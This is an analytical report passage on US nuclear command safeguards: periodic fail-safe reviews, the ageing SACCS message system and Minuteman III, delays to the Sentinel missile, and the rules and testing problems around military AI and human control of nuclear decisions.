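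Lyman insists that the purpose was not to stop a rogue crew. He says the committee examined that danger and dismissed it, but thought that with the Cold War over, the Navy could accept slightly less readiness in return for a lower risk of war. The code would also give an honest captain a second proof that the order was real, because separate organisations produce and distribute the authentication card and the combination. As a former submariner, Lyman has reason to defend the reliability of crews, and the committee's own reasoning remains largely secret. Whatever its purpose, a safe that the crew cannot open also makes it harder to launch without orders.

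NTI, working from secondary sources, dates the change to 1996 or 1997. Lyman, who wrote soon afterwards, reports that the Navy installed the safes in the summer of 1997 and put the system fully into force on 1 October. Minuteman had received an outside code about twenty years earlier through Rivet Save, a project to cut staff, whereas the Navy acted because outsiders had asked whether the old arrangement was still justified.

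Even then, the recommendation took five years to carry out. Cheney had to direct the Navy to comply, and President Clinton later made the requirement a presidential directive.

### Reviews after scandals

Later outside reviews mostly followed embarrassing failures. In August 2007 airmen moved six nuclear-armed cruise missiles from North Dakota to Louisiana without authorisation. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Investigator praised Air Force's nuclear unit* reports that Larry Welch, a retired general and former top nuclear commander, led the first outside inquiry, which published its findings in February 2008.

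Six years later, allegations that Air Force and Navy personnel had cheated on exams about nuclear work led the defense secretary, Chuck Hagel, to order two more reviews, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. One was internal, and Hagel gave the other to Welch and a retired admiral. Their team visited every Navy and Air Force nuclear force in the United States, according to the draft they sent to the Department of Defense (2014). They listened to the people who did the work, which is a good way to discover rules that staff have quietly bypassed. But Hagel had asked how to strengthen the conduct of the mission, which is a narrower question than whether its safeguards still suited the threats.

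Hagel's choice of Welch also suggests how hard it is to find independent reviewers. Few people have both the knowledge and the security clearance to judge a nuclear command system, and most of those who do once helped run one. In 1990 the Drell panel noted the same problem in warhead design, where a few contractors and government laboratories employed most of the specialists.

In the defence act for fiscal 2014, Congress also created a permanent council of senior officials to oversee the leadership's command and communications system. According to the Congressional Research Service, some members of Congress still doubted whether the Pentagon was giving enough priority to modernising it. Unlike a temporary committee, a permanent council can follow up a problem for years, but its members oversee a system that their own department runs.

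### The review Congress required in 2021

President Biden signed the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2022* on 27 December 2021. Section 1644 required the secretary of defense to arrange an independent review of the safety, security and reliability of nuclear weapons and related systems, "in a manner similar to" the Kirkpatrick committee's. NTI had worked with Congress to obtain this requirement. In its Nuclear Posture Review, a statement of nuclear policy released on 27 October 2022, the administration promised to commission the study and explicitly extended it to missile warning.

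NTI's fact sheet *The Fail-Safe Review* states that the law requires a formal federal advisory committee. The wording Andreasen quotes requires only an independent review conducted in a similar way. The difference affects the public because a formal committee would normally have had a published charter setting out its task.

Andreasen expected results in the autumn of 2024. NTI says the review "was concluded in 2024 and briefed to Congress". NTI follows the subject closely and is probably right, but neither the Pentagon nor Congress appears to have confirmed this publicly. No findings or recommendations seem to be public either, so outsiders cannot tell whether anyone has acted on them.

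The same law had a very different result on another subject, American nuclear strategy. It created a commission of twelve Republicans and Democrats, which, according to the Congressional Research Service, met from July 2022 to August 2023 and issued a consensus report that October. A study of strategy is easier to publish than a study of weaknesses, but the Pentagon eventually released part of the Kirkpatrick report, which suggests that a review of safeguards need not stay entirely secret forever.

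### The secret evaluation of 2025

On 25 June 2025 the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General completed its *Evaluation of DoD's Ability to Maintain Command and Control of Nuclear Forces* (2025), a study of whether leaders could still control nuclear forces after a nuclear attack. The public notice lists the title, date and report number, and states that the contents are classified, that no redacted version exists and that anyone who wants the report must file a freedom-of-information request.

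There are good reasons for the secrecy, since a list of the links most likely to fail after an attack would help an enemy choose its targets and might tempt it to attack. But the secrecy also prevents the public from knowing whether the inspectors found any serious problems. After the NORAD false alarms of 1979 and 1980, by contrast, senators and congressional auditors published their findings, so outsiders could judge them.

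Members of Congress with the right clearances may be able to read the 2025 evaluation and press for changes. If they do nothing, voters will not know whether they should have acted. The inspector general could, without revealing any weakness, publish how many recommendations there were and how many the Pentagon had carried out. Those figures would show whether officials were ignoring the recommendations, though not whether the recommendations were wise.

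### The case for regular reviews

In September 2026 Isabelle Williams, a senior director at NTI, called for periodic reviews in every nuclear-armed state. In NTI's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, she argues that earlier reviewers could assume that nuclear systems mostly behave as designed, that human judgement remains central, and that engineers can test the systems adequately. AI may make all three assumptions false.

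Williams's main concern is AI that shapes a decision without making it. If AI helps to analyse intelligence, interpret warnings or compare options, a president could keep the sole right to order a launch and still depend on software to understand what is happening. A rule that a human must decide would not address this problem. Commercial firms build most advanced AI. Williams thinks their engineers generally do not understand nuclear operations and many nuclear officials do not understand AI. A review could bring the two groups together and find out where the military already uses such software.

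Scharre and Depp (2026) write in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that AI in nuclear operations is "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, although work continues on uses such as protecting command networks from cyberattack. This weakens the claim that the launch system itself needs urgent attention. But they also say the Pentagon is concentrating on AI for planning and intelligence analysis, which are among the uses that worry Williams. A review limited to launch equipment would miss these uses.

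Reviews also have a diplomatic advantage because a government can examine its own forces without a treaty, foreign inspectors or an admission to its rivals. This matters more now that agreements are failing. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) notes that New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor, and that the 2026 conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without an agreed document.

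The same independence makes the reviews hard to verify. A government could announce one, keep the results secret and change nothing. Since 2023 NTI and its partners have held workshops with officials and experts from China, France, Britain, India and Pakistan, but attending a workshop is a much smaller commitment than letting outsiders question launch procedures. Russia is not on that list, although Igor Ivanov, a former Russian foreign minister, helped lead a group that called for such reviews in all nuclear-weapon states.

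The long gap between American reviews is easier to fix. If the review required in 2021 did finish in 2024, it came 32 years after the Kirkpatrick report. Suppose that a rule is equally likely to go out of date at any time between two reviews, and that only a review will reveal it. An outdated rule would then stay in force for an average of 16 years before anyone noticed if reviews were 32 years apart, and two and a half years if they were five years apart. If each correction then took five years, as it did for the submarine code, the total delay would average 21 years in the first case and seven and a half in the second.

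More frequent reviews would therefore shorten the delay a great deal at first, but slow corrections would soon account for most of what remained. AI software may also change several times within five years, so a major change to a system would need its own review, regardless of the schedule. Andreasen wants the president to make the reviews regular and ensure that officials carry out the resulting recommendations. The part of the 2021 law that he quotes requires only the review. A future law could also require the secretary of defense to accept or reject each recommendation by a fixed date and give Congress the reasons, in secret if necessary.

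## Nuclear command and missile systems kept past their planned life, 2014 to 2026

The Drell panel found in 1990 that warheads below the safety standards of the time stayed in service while the military waited for new ones. The military later kept an aging message network and missile force in service while it waited for replacements. The Strategic Automated Command and Control System (SACCS), which carries emergency action messages to American nuclear forces, still used 8-inch floppy disks and a 1970s computer in the 2010s. The Minuteman III missile, which the Air Force fielded in 1970 and expected to keep for ten years, may have to serve until 2050. The Air Force has replaced parts of both systems, so each now combines old and new components.

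### The computer behind the floppy disks

The television programme *60 Minutes* drew public attention to the disks in 2014. GAO's *Information Technology*, a 2016 survey of ageing government computer systems, lists SACCS as 53 years old and running on an IBM Series/1. IBM introduced that model in 1976, so SACCS had probably changed computers at least once. According to The Hill's *US nuclear emergency messaging system still uses floppy disks*, GAO explained in a footnote what a floppy disk was and noted that a modern flash drive can hold as much data as 3.2 million of them.

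A Pentagon spokeswoman, quoted by New Hampshire Public Radio (2016), replied that SACCS remained in use "because, in short, it still works". According to FedTech (2016), the department also argued that such old technology isolates the system from cyberattack. GAO's main complaint was that repairs were difficult because spare parts were obsolete and hard to find. The U.S. Air Force's *Worldwide Joint Strategic Communications*, in the budget request for fiscal 2018, also warned that SACCS might be unable to operate once the remaining spares ran out.

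A SACCS breakdown would not necessarily stop a launch order, because other systems carry the same messages. HigherGov's *Worldwide Joint Strategic Communications*, a summary of later Air Force budget papers, describes SACCS as the main "non-survivable" link, meaning planners do not count on it after a nuclear attack.

In June 2019, two years late, the Air Force replaced the disks with solid-state storage, which has no moving parts. The change attracted little notice until Insinna reported it that October in *The US nuclear forces' Dr. Strangelove-era messaging system*. The Series/1 computer remained in use. Oakes writes in an Air Force article, *New construction begins at Offutt, SACCS to receive new home*, that it had run without interruption in the same place in Nebraska for more than 40 years. The software was much newer because Air Force programmers constantly rewrote it, especially the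 parts that missile crews see.

| Part of SACCS | Plan in 2016 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Floppy disks | Replace by 2017 | The Air Force replaced them in June 2019 |
| Terminals and the processors that connect them | Update by the end of fiscal 2017 | Still unclear in October 2019 |
| Whole system, including the Series/1 | Replace by 2020 | Delivery in steps until fiscal 2030 |

The full replacement is therefore about ten years late. HigherGov's summary puts it in an early phase, in which engineers reduce technical risks before full development. Plans for 2025 and 2026 still included modernising the mainframe, so the Series/1 was probably still in use when officials wrote them. The papers also describe some of the equipment as beyond repair.

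SACCS now uses time-division multiplexing, in which each sender has a fixed time slot on a shared line. Its successor will use Internet Protocol (IP), in which equipment splits a message into small packets and labels each with an address. The change should make the system cheaper to run and easier to connect to other systems, but it will remove part of the isolation that the Pentagon cited in 2016.

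### Why Minuteman III may serve until 2050

The Minuteman III force has 400 missiles, 450 silos and 45 underground launch centres. In 2021 the Air Force told Congress that the system would reach the end of its life in 2036. GAO's *ICBM Modernization* (2025) reported that the Air Force was considering keeping it until 2050, which would bring its service to 80 years, and that the office in charge of the missile thought this feasible.

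Liang (2025) points out in *GAO: ‘Feasible’ to Operate Minuteman III Through 2050* that the finding casts doubt on earlier statements by Air Force officials that they could not extend the missile's life any further. Officials who wanted money for a new missile had a reason to stress the limits of Minuteman III, and the Air Force has a reason to be optimistic about it now that the replacement is late. Neither estimate is necessarily wrong, since an extension can be feasible and still be expensive and risky.

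Northrop Grumman is building the new missile, Sentinel. In January 2024 the Air Force told Congress that the missile's unit cost had grown by 37 percent. The law treats growth of 25 percent as critical and requires the Pentagon to end such a programme unless it certifies that the work should continue. The Pentagon certified Sentinel that July but withdrew its approval for full development, known as Milestone B. According to GAO, the Pentagon attributed the growth to an unrealistic schedule, poor engineering management with an incomplete basic design, and a weakened missile industry. Long service lives probably contributed to the industry's decline, because companies lose skills and suppliers when they rarely build a new missile.

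Officials say that construction caused most of the trouble, not the missile. The Air Force had planned to reuse much of what it built for Minuteman, then found that many structures were too old or too expensive to upgrade. In spring 2025 it decided to dig 450 new silos. An official notice of 9 October 2026 calls the earlier plan "unachievable", according to The Vanguard USA's *Sentinel ICBM review reopens as Air Force turns to new silos*. That plan, approved in 2023, would have reused 80 percent of the existing cable routes. Hadley's *Air Force May Buy Land for 120 New Sentinel ICBM Silos* (2026) reports that up to 120 of the new silos may stand on land the Air Force does not yet own. The Air Force expects to finish the environmental review of the new plan in spring 2028.

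GAO's *Intercontinental Ballistic Missile Modernization Faces Critical Risks and Opportunities* (February 2026) found that the Air Force and its contractor still had no final software design, although development had begun in 2020. They had also not decided how to measure progress and were drawing up a new delivery schedule. Some officials doubted that the contractor could finish the software on time.

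More recent news is better for the Sentinel missile than for the programme as a whole. In February GAO put the first test flight in March 2028. By September the Air Force was preparing to fly in June 2027, according to Defense Daily's *Design for Ground Support of Sentinel 'Has Really Turned the Corner'*. Northrop Grumman has since announced that the Air Force approved a first flight planned for 2027, the Russian news agency Interfax reported on 2 December in *ВВС США утвердило намеченное на 2027 год первое летное испытание МБР Sentinel*.

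| | Earlier plan | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Silos | Reuse the old ones | Dig 450 new ones |
| Cost | $77.7 billion | At least $141 billion, with a new estimate still to come |
| Approval for full development | Given in 2020, withdrawn in 2024 | New decision expected in December |
| First test flight | About 2024 | June 2027 |
| First missiles in service | 2029 | Early 2030s |
| Last Minuteman III out of service | 2036 | Possibly 2050 |

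Losey's *US Air Force sees early 2030s rollout for revamped Sentinel nuclear missile* (2026) gives the original cost and the 2029 date. General Dale White, who oversees the programme, told reporters in September that officials were not "anywhere near a number" for the new cost, according to Military Times' *Sentinel ICBM achieves vertical stacking ahead of 2027 initial flight testing* (2026).

Engineers recently stacked an inert Sentinel upright at Vandenberg Space Force Base in California. This showed that the stages fit together and that crews can handle them, but it could not test the launch software. The first flight will launch from a pad, so it will not test the new silos either. Even if the first Sentinels enter service in the early 2030s, Minuteman III has to cover the remaining targets until crews have installed the rest.

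### Fewer test flights as the missile ages

The Air Force regularly removes the warheads from a Minuteman III and launches it from California to check its reliability and accuracy. Each flight uses up a missile and parts that may be impossible to replace. In March 2020 the secretary of defense let the Air Force fly fewer tests a year to save parts. Because of Sentinel's delays, the tests must now continue until 2045, but GAO found no plan for them beyond 2030.

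The Air Force flew its latest test on 17 November 2026. It has now launched more than 300 test missiles, according to The Vanguard USA's *Air Force Test-Launches Unarmed Minuteman III ICBM* (2026). Most of those missiles were younger than the ones on duty today, so their successes reveal little about faults that appear only after 50 years.

If ageing parts began to make one missile in ten fail (an invented rate), the chance of seeing at least one failure in *n* test flights would be 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which first passes 90 percent at 22 flights. The Air Force would need five and a half years to fly that many at four flights a year, or eleven years at two. Even then, it would have to decide whether a single failure was a sign of ageing or bad luck. Ground tests of motors and electronics can shorten the wait, but they do not test the whole missile in flight.

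Officials told GAO that the Minuteman III missile is performing well and that they have enough missiles to keep the required number on alert until 2050. They were less sure about the electrical equipment on the ground, where small components such as resistors and capacitors could degrade too far. In May 2026 the Air Force asked companies how to keep the guidance system working until 2050, according to Defence Blog's *U.S. Air Force looks to keep Minuteman III guidance system running* (2026).

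GAO made six recommendations in 2025, including a plan for test flights after 2030 and a single plan for managing the risks of the changeover. The Air Force agreed with all six but did not say what it would do about them. In February 2026, GAO reported that the risk plan still did not exist.

### Maintenance records in 60 places

Engineers need a part's drawings, repair history and test results to predict when it will wear out. The Air Force keeps this information about Minuteman III in roughly 60 separate systems, some of them on local hard drives, and has no central way to manage them. On 24 July 2026 it asked companies for an AI agent, a program that can carry out multi-step tasks, to bring the data together. Breaking Defense's *Air Force seeks AI tool to help manage Minuteman III ICBM sustainment* (2026) reports that earlier attempts to build one central system had failed "due to a range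 of challenges".

The agent would collect drawings and maintenance data from the different systems and display them in one place in near real time. It would start with sensitive but unclassified information and might later handle secret files. The request gives it no role in launching or operating missiles. The Air Force has only requested information and may never buy such a tool.

The scattered records are a more immediate problem than lost launch codes or forgotten orders, and software that finds the right drawing could save engineers many hours. But some of the records probably disagree. If one file shows that technicians replaced a capacitor in 2009 and another shows that they did not, a summary could hide the conflict. An engineer might then leave a worn part in a silo or throw away a good one that is no longer made. The software would be safer if it showed each entry's source and left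 the engineer to resolve contradictions. Putting the data in one place would also make it easier to steal, since a spy would no longer have to search 60 systems for the missile's weak points.

### Whether old equipment is safer

Supporters of old equipment argue that it is hard for outsiders to reach over a network, that staff know how it behaves, and that decades of use have exposed its faults. Lieutenant Colonel Jason Rossi, whose squadron maintained SACCS, told Insinna in 2019, "You can't hack something that doesn't have an IP address." The Washington Times (2019) wrote that people considered the system unhackable.

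Rossi was right that an attacker could not break into SACCS over the internet. But a bribed technician, a tampered spare part or malicious code could still do harm, and programmers were changing the system's code all the time. Rossi also acknowledged that the Air Force had recently improved the system's speed or connectivity, but did not say which.

The planned move to IP will further weaken Rossi's argument. An IP network can stay separate from the public internet, but many more people know how to attack IP equipment than a Series/1. Rossi himself warned in Oakes's article that it would be "dangerous to assume" his unit could run commercial technology in the same way as the old system. The Air Force plans a security centre to watch the new network for intrusions, an expense that the old system's isolation helped it avoid.

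Familiar behaviour is an advantage when something breaks. Some of Rossi's staff could identify a faulty part from an error code alone. They repaired circuit boards under a microscope, sometimes replacing a single copper wire, whereas technicians on a modern system would throw the board away. The Air Force hired civilians for this work because airmen would have needed years of training to match them. The advantage therefore depends on a few people and disappears when they retire. Missile maintenance has a similar weakness because a maintainer needs about six years to become fully trained, according to officials who spoke to GAO.

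Old systems may also depend on each other in ways that nobody has recorded. Gebara (2026), the Air Force general responsible for nuclear policy, testified in *FY27 Budget Request for Nuclear Forces and Atomic Energy Defense Activities* that the United States has over 150 nuclear command systems. The Congressional Research Service cites a Congressional Budget Office estimate that sustaining and modernising nuclear command would cost $154 billion from 2025 through 2034. An engineer who replaces one system has to know which others rely on it, but the Sentinel planners did not know even the condition of their own silos well enough to realise they could not reuse them.

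Replacement is also risky, because the old and new equipment will have to work together for years. SACCS's successor must carry messages to both Minuteman III and Sentinel. Some crews will learn both missiles, as an Air Force training commander explains in Eurasia Review's *Sentinel ICBM Program Gains Momentum* (2026), and guards will have to protect both. Engineers may have tested the old network with the old missile for decades, and the new network with the new missile in a laboratory, but never the new network with the old missile under wartime conditions. The Patriot battery at Dhahran probably failed for a similar reason, because a correct new routine was running alongside an old one.

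On balance, the case for replacement is stronger, because the benefits of old equipment shrink every year while parts and experts become scarcer, but there is little reason to rush. Running the old message network alongside the new one until crews have practised with every combination would cost more and require technicians to keep repairing old equipment for longer, but it would make a mistake in the new network less likely to block a valid order. This is possible only while the old network still has spares, so a replacement that starts too late may have to be rushed.

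### Old missiles with new codes, new missiles with old rules

Gebara told Congress in April 2026 that the nuclear systems were "decades past their planned lifespans" and that engineers had developed them for "a strategic environment that no longer exists". He used both points to argue for new equipment. New equipment would solve the problem of age, but it would suit the changed strategic environment only if its purpose also changed. The Air Force plans to put Sentinel, a land-based missile, in silos near the same three bases, with one new silo for each old one.

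Gebara would reply that the basic design still suits the present. He argues that hundreds of scattered silos give any enemy too many targets, and that the missiles can change targets quickly, which is useful against several rivals at once. This defence is reasonable, but it also means that the changes in the world he describes are a reason to review the force, and only sometimes a reason to replace it.

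In 1973, when the Minuteman force was much younger, crews could enable their missiles without an outside code. The Air Force now changes the codes every year. The current life-extension work includes the missiles' cryptographic equipment, so an old missile can be better protected against misuse than it was when new. Similarly, removing the floppy disks made SACCS easier to maintain but did not by itself change who could send a launch order or what the crews would do with it.

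The 50 empty Minuteman silos show how a rule can remain in place after its original reason has gone. The Air Force emptied them to comply with the New START treaty, which expired in February 2026. In November it still had 400 missiles in service. The treaty is no longer a reason to keep that number, but there may be other good reasons, such as cost, restraint or a shortage of parts. Whether the limit is outdated depends on whether officials have weighed those reasons since February and decided to keep it, not on the age of the missiles.

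When the Pentagon let Sentinel continue in 2024, it told the Air Force to recheck all the operational requirements. That was a good opportunity to question old assumptions. The part of this review that White has described publicly began with the size of the launch complexes. Nothing he said suggests that the generals also asked whether a president should still have only minutes to decide whether to launch.

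At least one Minuteman rule will be hard to carry over to Sentinel unchanged. Any two of the five crews in a Minuteman squadron can launch its 50 missiles. Sentinel will have 24 launch centres where Minuteman has 45, according to Northrop Grumman. If the Air Force kept squadrons of 50 missiles, each would have fewer than three centres on average, so an attack that destroyed two might leave a squadron with too few crews to launch. If it let all eight centres at a base control that base's 150 missiles, and still required only two crews, two disloyal crews could launch three times as many missiles as they could today. Requiring more crews would reduce that danger but make a valid launch easier to block. Northrop Grumman expects Sentinel to serve for about 50 years, so the choice may last into the 2080s.

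## AI in nuclear and military systems, 2019 to 2026

The AI agent that the Air Force wants for Minuteman maintenance records would have no part in launching missiles, and as far as public statements show, neither does any other AI used around American nuclear forces. The Pentagon's software sorts data, protects networks and helps planners, and it may soon help crews judge whether a missile warning is real. All of this work comes before a launch decision, but most rules on AI and nuclear weapons cover only the decision itself. Very few of the rules require anyone to check by a set date that an approved system still works.

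### Where the military uses AI

The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), a speech by Daryl Kimball, who directs an arms control advocacy group, quotes two official statements. In October 2024, the commander of US nuclear forces said that advanced AI improved "our deterrence posture" and could help integrate conventional and nuclear forces. In March 2026, the current commander called AI and machine learning "now integral to USSTRATCOM's mission" because they help staff interpret large streams of data.

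That sounds stronger than Scharre and Depp's judgement that nuclear AI is a lower priority at the Pentagon, but both can be right. Strategic Command can use AI on ordinary intelligence data without giving it any part in a launch order, and neither of the statements Kimball quoted mentions warning or launch. A commander also has a reason to advertise how much AI his staff use when his department wants an "AI-first" workforce.

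Two development projects come closer to the warning system, according to *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026). In 2024 Northrop Grumman was writing machine-learning software for the Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether it is likely to be a missile, so that operators see fewer false tracks. In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, announced plans for software that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence and find connections that analysts might miss. Today's warning systems already track launches semi-automatically, and people interpret the results.

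No public evidence shows that any country has given a machine-learning system authority to launch nuclear weapons. Perimeter, the Soviet system for ordering retaliation, follows written rules and, according to the better-sourced accounts, leaves the decision to a crew. The lack of evidence is more reassuring about the United States than about Russia or China, which publish less. Pranay Vaddi, a former White House arms-control official, points out in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that how each country builds AI into its military is a well-kept secret.

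The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* argues that the kind of AI the United States used against Iran will spread to "left of launch" operations, which try to stop an enemy's missiles before launch by cyberattack, sabotage or bombing. Part of its evidence is a $200 million Air Force contract with Rhombus, a company that sells software for predicting what adversaries will do. The contract shows that the Air Force is paying for software to support strategic decisions, but not that the software guides attacks on nuclear forces. Rhombus officials cite a case that counts against this argument, in which their software identified activity at Pakistani bases that others could have mistaken for nuclear preparations.

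The New Republic also reports that Rhombus's software made about 32,000 predictions in 2023 and that 25,000 of them, or 78 percent, were accurate. That figure is hard to interpret without a list of the predictions, because attacks are so rare that a useless program that predicted "no attack" every day would be far more accurate.

AI can also make an old system out of date without being part of it. Jack Shanahan, a retired general and former head of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, has said that widespread use of AI to find and continuously monitor other states' nuclear forces would be especially destabilising. Britain's letters of last resort, for example, are written on the assumption that a submarine on patrol can hide and wait. If AI ever made submarines easy to find, that assumption would be wrong even though nobody had changed the submarine or the letter.

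### How a model ages without changing

A learned system that nobody retrains will still give the same output for the same input in ten years, but the inputs will have changed.

Suppose engineers trained a filter to identify missile tracks using ten years of recordings. Since then, private companies have begun launching many more rockets, an adversary has fielded a glide vehicle that flies lower than a ballistic warhead, and a new satellite measures heat slightly differently from the old one. The filter still sorts each track according to patterns in the old recordings. No part has broken, and the filter would still get its original score on the original test.

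Even a rise in the number of familiar events can make alarms less informative. In the following illustration, every figure is invented. A detector wrongly flags 0.1 percent of harmless events and never misses an attack. The chance of a real attack is one in 100 each year. If *N* is the number of harmless events a year and *e* is the error rate, the share of alarms that are real is

0.01 ÷ (0.01 + *N* × *e*)

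| Illustrative conditions | Harmless events a year | Wrongly flagged | False alarms a year | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When engineers tested it | 1,000 | 0.1% | 1 | 1 in 101 |
| Ten times as many events | 10,000 | 0.1% | 10 | 1 in 1,001 |
| As many events, some of unfamiliar kinds | 10,000 | 0.5% | 50 | 1 in 5,001 |

The detector's error rate is the same in the first and second rows, so an inspector who measured only accuracy would pass it both times. But an officer who hears the alarm should be about ten times more doubtful in the second case, and training or a manual written for the quieter years would give the officer the wrong level of confidence. In the third row the detector is also less accurate, because some events no longer resemble its training examples.

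Adding an independent sensor is a better remedy for false alarms than making the detector less sensitive, which might cause it to miss a real attack. If a second system wrongly confirmed only 1 percent of the false alarms, ten a year would fall to one every ten years. But the two systems have to fail for different reasons. Two models trained on the same recordings might both mistake the same new rocket for a missile, and their agreement would then be very weak evidence of an attack.

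The main danger in software that combines satellite and radar data is that, if everyone on the warning conference sees the same combined picture, an error in the software reaches all of them at once. During the NORAD false alarms of 1979 and 1980, officers recognised the mistake because they could look at sensor data that had not passed through the faulty equipment. The Pentagon could preserve this check by keeping the separate displays and requiring crews to use them.

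There seem to be no public figures for how quickly military warning models lose accuracy, and civilian experience is a limited guide. A bank that uses a model to spot fraud learns within weeks which payments customers dispute, so it can measure any decline in accuracy. A missile-warning team can count false alarms but not misses, so its model could fail to detect a new kind of attack even while false alarms stayed rare. An adversary also has a reason to look for missiles or flight paths that the model handles badly, a problem that weather and traffic forecasters do not face.

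### Why an update can make old tests worthless

Engineers can retrain a model on recent data, but tests of the old version may no longer apply. Retraining changes many of the model's numbers at once, so a correction for one kind of track can alter the model's response to others. A filter that has learned to ignore a new commercial rocket might also start to ignore a missile that looks similar. The Patriot failure at Dhahran probably also resulted from an improvement to the software, but engineers could trace that fault to particular lines of code.

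Testing a replacement also takes time. To be 95 percent confident that a detector wrongly flags fewer than 0.1 percent of harmless events, a tester would need to observe about 3,000 such events without a false alarm, since 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.05. At 1,000 events a year, that would take three years of live operation. If engineers retrained the model every year, they would replace each version before finishing this test.

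Replaying old recordings is much faster. A new version can process ten years of tracks in an afternoon, and engineers should run this test. But a good score proves little if the recordings were also in the training data, and old recordings contain nothing that first appeared this year. A sensible compromise is to run the new version beside the old one for several months, with crews relying only on the old one, and to investigate every track on which the two disagree.

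The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, directs the armed forces and intelligence agencies to make the most advanced AI models available "without delay". It also requires that no company be able to change a model that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. The second requirement is a safeguard because nobody can retest a system after a change they don't know about, but the pressure for speed makes it more likely that a new version will arrive before anyone has finished testing the last one.

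### Rules about who decides

In 2022 the Biden administration promised to keep a human "in the loop" for "all actions critical to informing and executing decisions by ..." to start or end nuclear use. Britain and France adopted their own versions later that year. Chris McGuire, a former official interviewed by ChinaTalk, had suggested the idea at the White House in 2021. He recalls that Pentagon staff thought it odd and let it into the Nuclear Posture Review almost because they had more pressing concerns.

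Congress put a similar principle into law in the defence act for fiscal 2025. The act makes it US policy that AI should not weaken nuclear safeguards, including the checking of orders and the need for positive human action to carry out a president's decision.

On 16 November 2024 President Biden and President Xi Jinping of China affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Vaddi prefers not to call this an agreement, because it is just the same sentence in both governments' accounts of a meeting. The statement is narrower than the 2022 promise because it doesn't cover informing the president. A government could let AI judge every warning and still honour it, as long as a person made the final choice.

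These three commitments are useful against a fully automatic launch system, but they do not address ageing systems. None of them requires anyone to retest the warning software a president relies on.

A president can also revoke executive commitments quickly. The June memorandum cancelled National Security Memorandum-25, a Biden order of October 2024, and its accompanying guidance. That guidance had barred agencies from using AI to remove humans from critical steps in a presidential decision on using nuclear weapons. The fiscal 2025 law still stands, and the replacement guidance or its classified annex may restore the ban. For now, the United States has lost one of its more specific rules on this subject as a side effect of an order to buy and use AI faster.

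Trump and Xi returned to the subject in September 2026. China's account of their meeting stated that people must keep AI under control. The American account announced a regular dialogue, with the next exchange due by November, and a channel for reporting AI incidents. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) notes that neither arrangement includes enforcement or verification. The channel could still help one country decide whether it was under attack if the other's software malfunctioned.

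### The American directive on autonomous weapons

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), contains the most detailed rules on testing. It applies to weapons that can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Three senior officials must normally approve such a weapon before full development and again before troops receive it.

The directive deals with time in several ways:

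- A weapon must complete its attack within a period and an area that fit the commander's intentions. If it can't, it must stop or ask an operator.
- Engineers must test later changes to make sure that they have not damaged critical safety features.
- Before troops receive a weapon, someone must be ready to monitor changes in its surroundings, its data inputs and the way people use it.
- A modified weapon needs new senior approval if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from those already approved.

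These rules are much better than a single test at the start. The monitoring rule in particular covers changes in the world around an unmodified weapon. But on a plain reading, such changes lead only to more testing, while the requirement for new senior approval applies to modified weapons. The service that owns the weapon also arranges the monitoring, so the people who would have to report a problem may be the ones who want to keep using it. The approval has no end date, so if nobody reports a change, a weapon approved in 2024 will still be approved in 2054.

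The time limit on an attack resembles the self-deactivation rule for land mines, although the directive excludes mines. It also excludes cyber tools and anything that isn't a weapon, so it wouldn't cover a missile-warning model or a program that ranks strike options. Most of the reported uses of AI around nuclear forces therefore lack these particular safeguards.

Supervised systems that defend staffed bases against sudden or massed attacks are also exempt from senior approval, though the testing and monitoring rules still apply. A Patriot battery in automatic mode would probably qualify, despite the deaths of 1991 and 2003. The exception exists because such systems have to act within seconds, but it means that senior officials may never have to re-examine the assumptions in the type of system whose failures are best documented.

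In an emergency, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the approvals. The fiscal 2026 defense act has a section on notification of these waivers, according to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*. Members of Congress who learn of a waiver can ask about it, but the directive does not require waivers to expire.

The Pentagon has revealed little about which weapons have gone through the review (DefenseScoop, *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*, 2026), so it is difficult to tell how well any of this works.

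### A yearly review of the rules

The June memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to update the directive and required a review every year after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) notes that the directive, which dates from 2012, had never had a fixed revision cycle. Annual reviews should help keep the rules current, but officials could revise the directive every year without reviewing the weapons already approved under it.

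The Pentagon does not appear to have published the update by late 2026. If it has missed the deadline, the only consequence is that the 2023 version stays in force. The same memorandum generally requires agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the new policy, and it limits any exception to one year. The White House set no such time limit on permission to use an autonomous weapon.

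Senator Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wrote to the defense secretary a week after the memorandum to ask how the Pentagon would protect troops and allies if a quick rewrite shortened testing or limited commanders' judgement (Gallego, 2026). The concern is fair, although a slow rewrite would leave the existing gaps open for longer.

The update could also change which systems the directive covers. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* favours tightening the current definitions. CSIS would go further and have the Pentagon treat a "kill chain", the linked steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system in its own right. The CSIS proposal would do more to address ageing systems, because targeting software that now counts as support could come under the testing and monitoring rules.

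Contract terms used to be another restraint on military AI. The Pentagon now wants suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models, and early in 2026 it took coercive action against the AI company Anthropic, which had refused to drop limits on fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes the dispute and new legislation that a Senate committee has approved. Removing such limits from contracts makes official rules more important.

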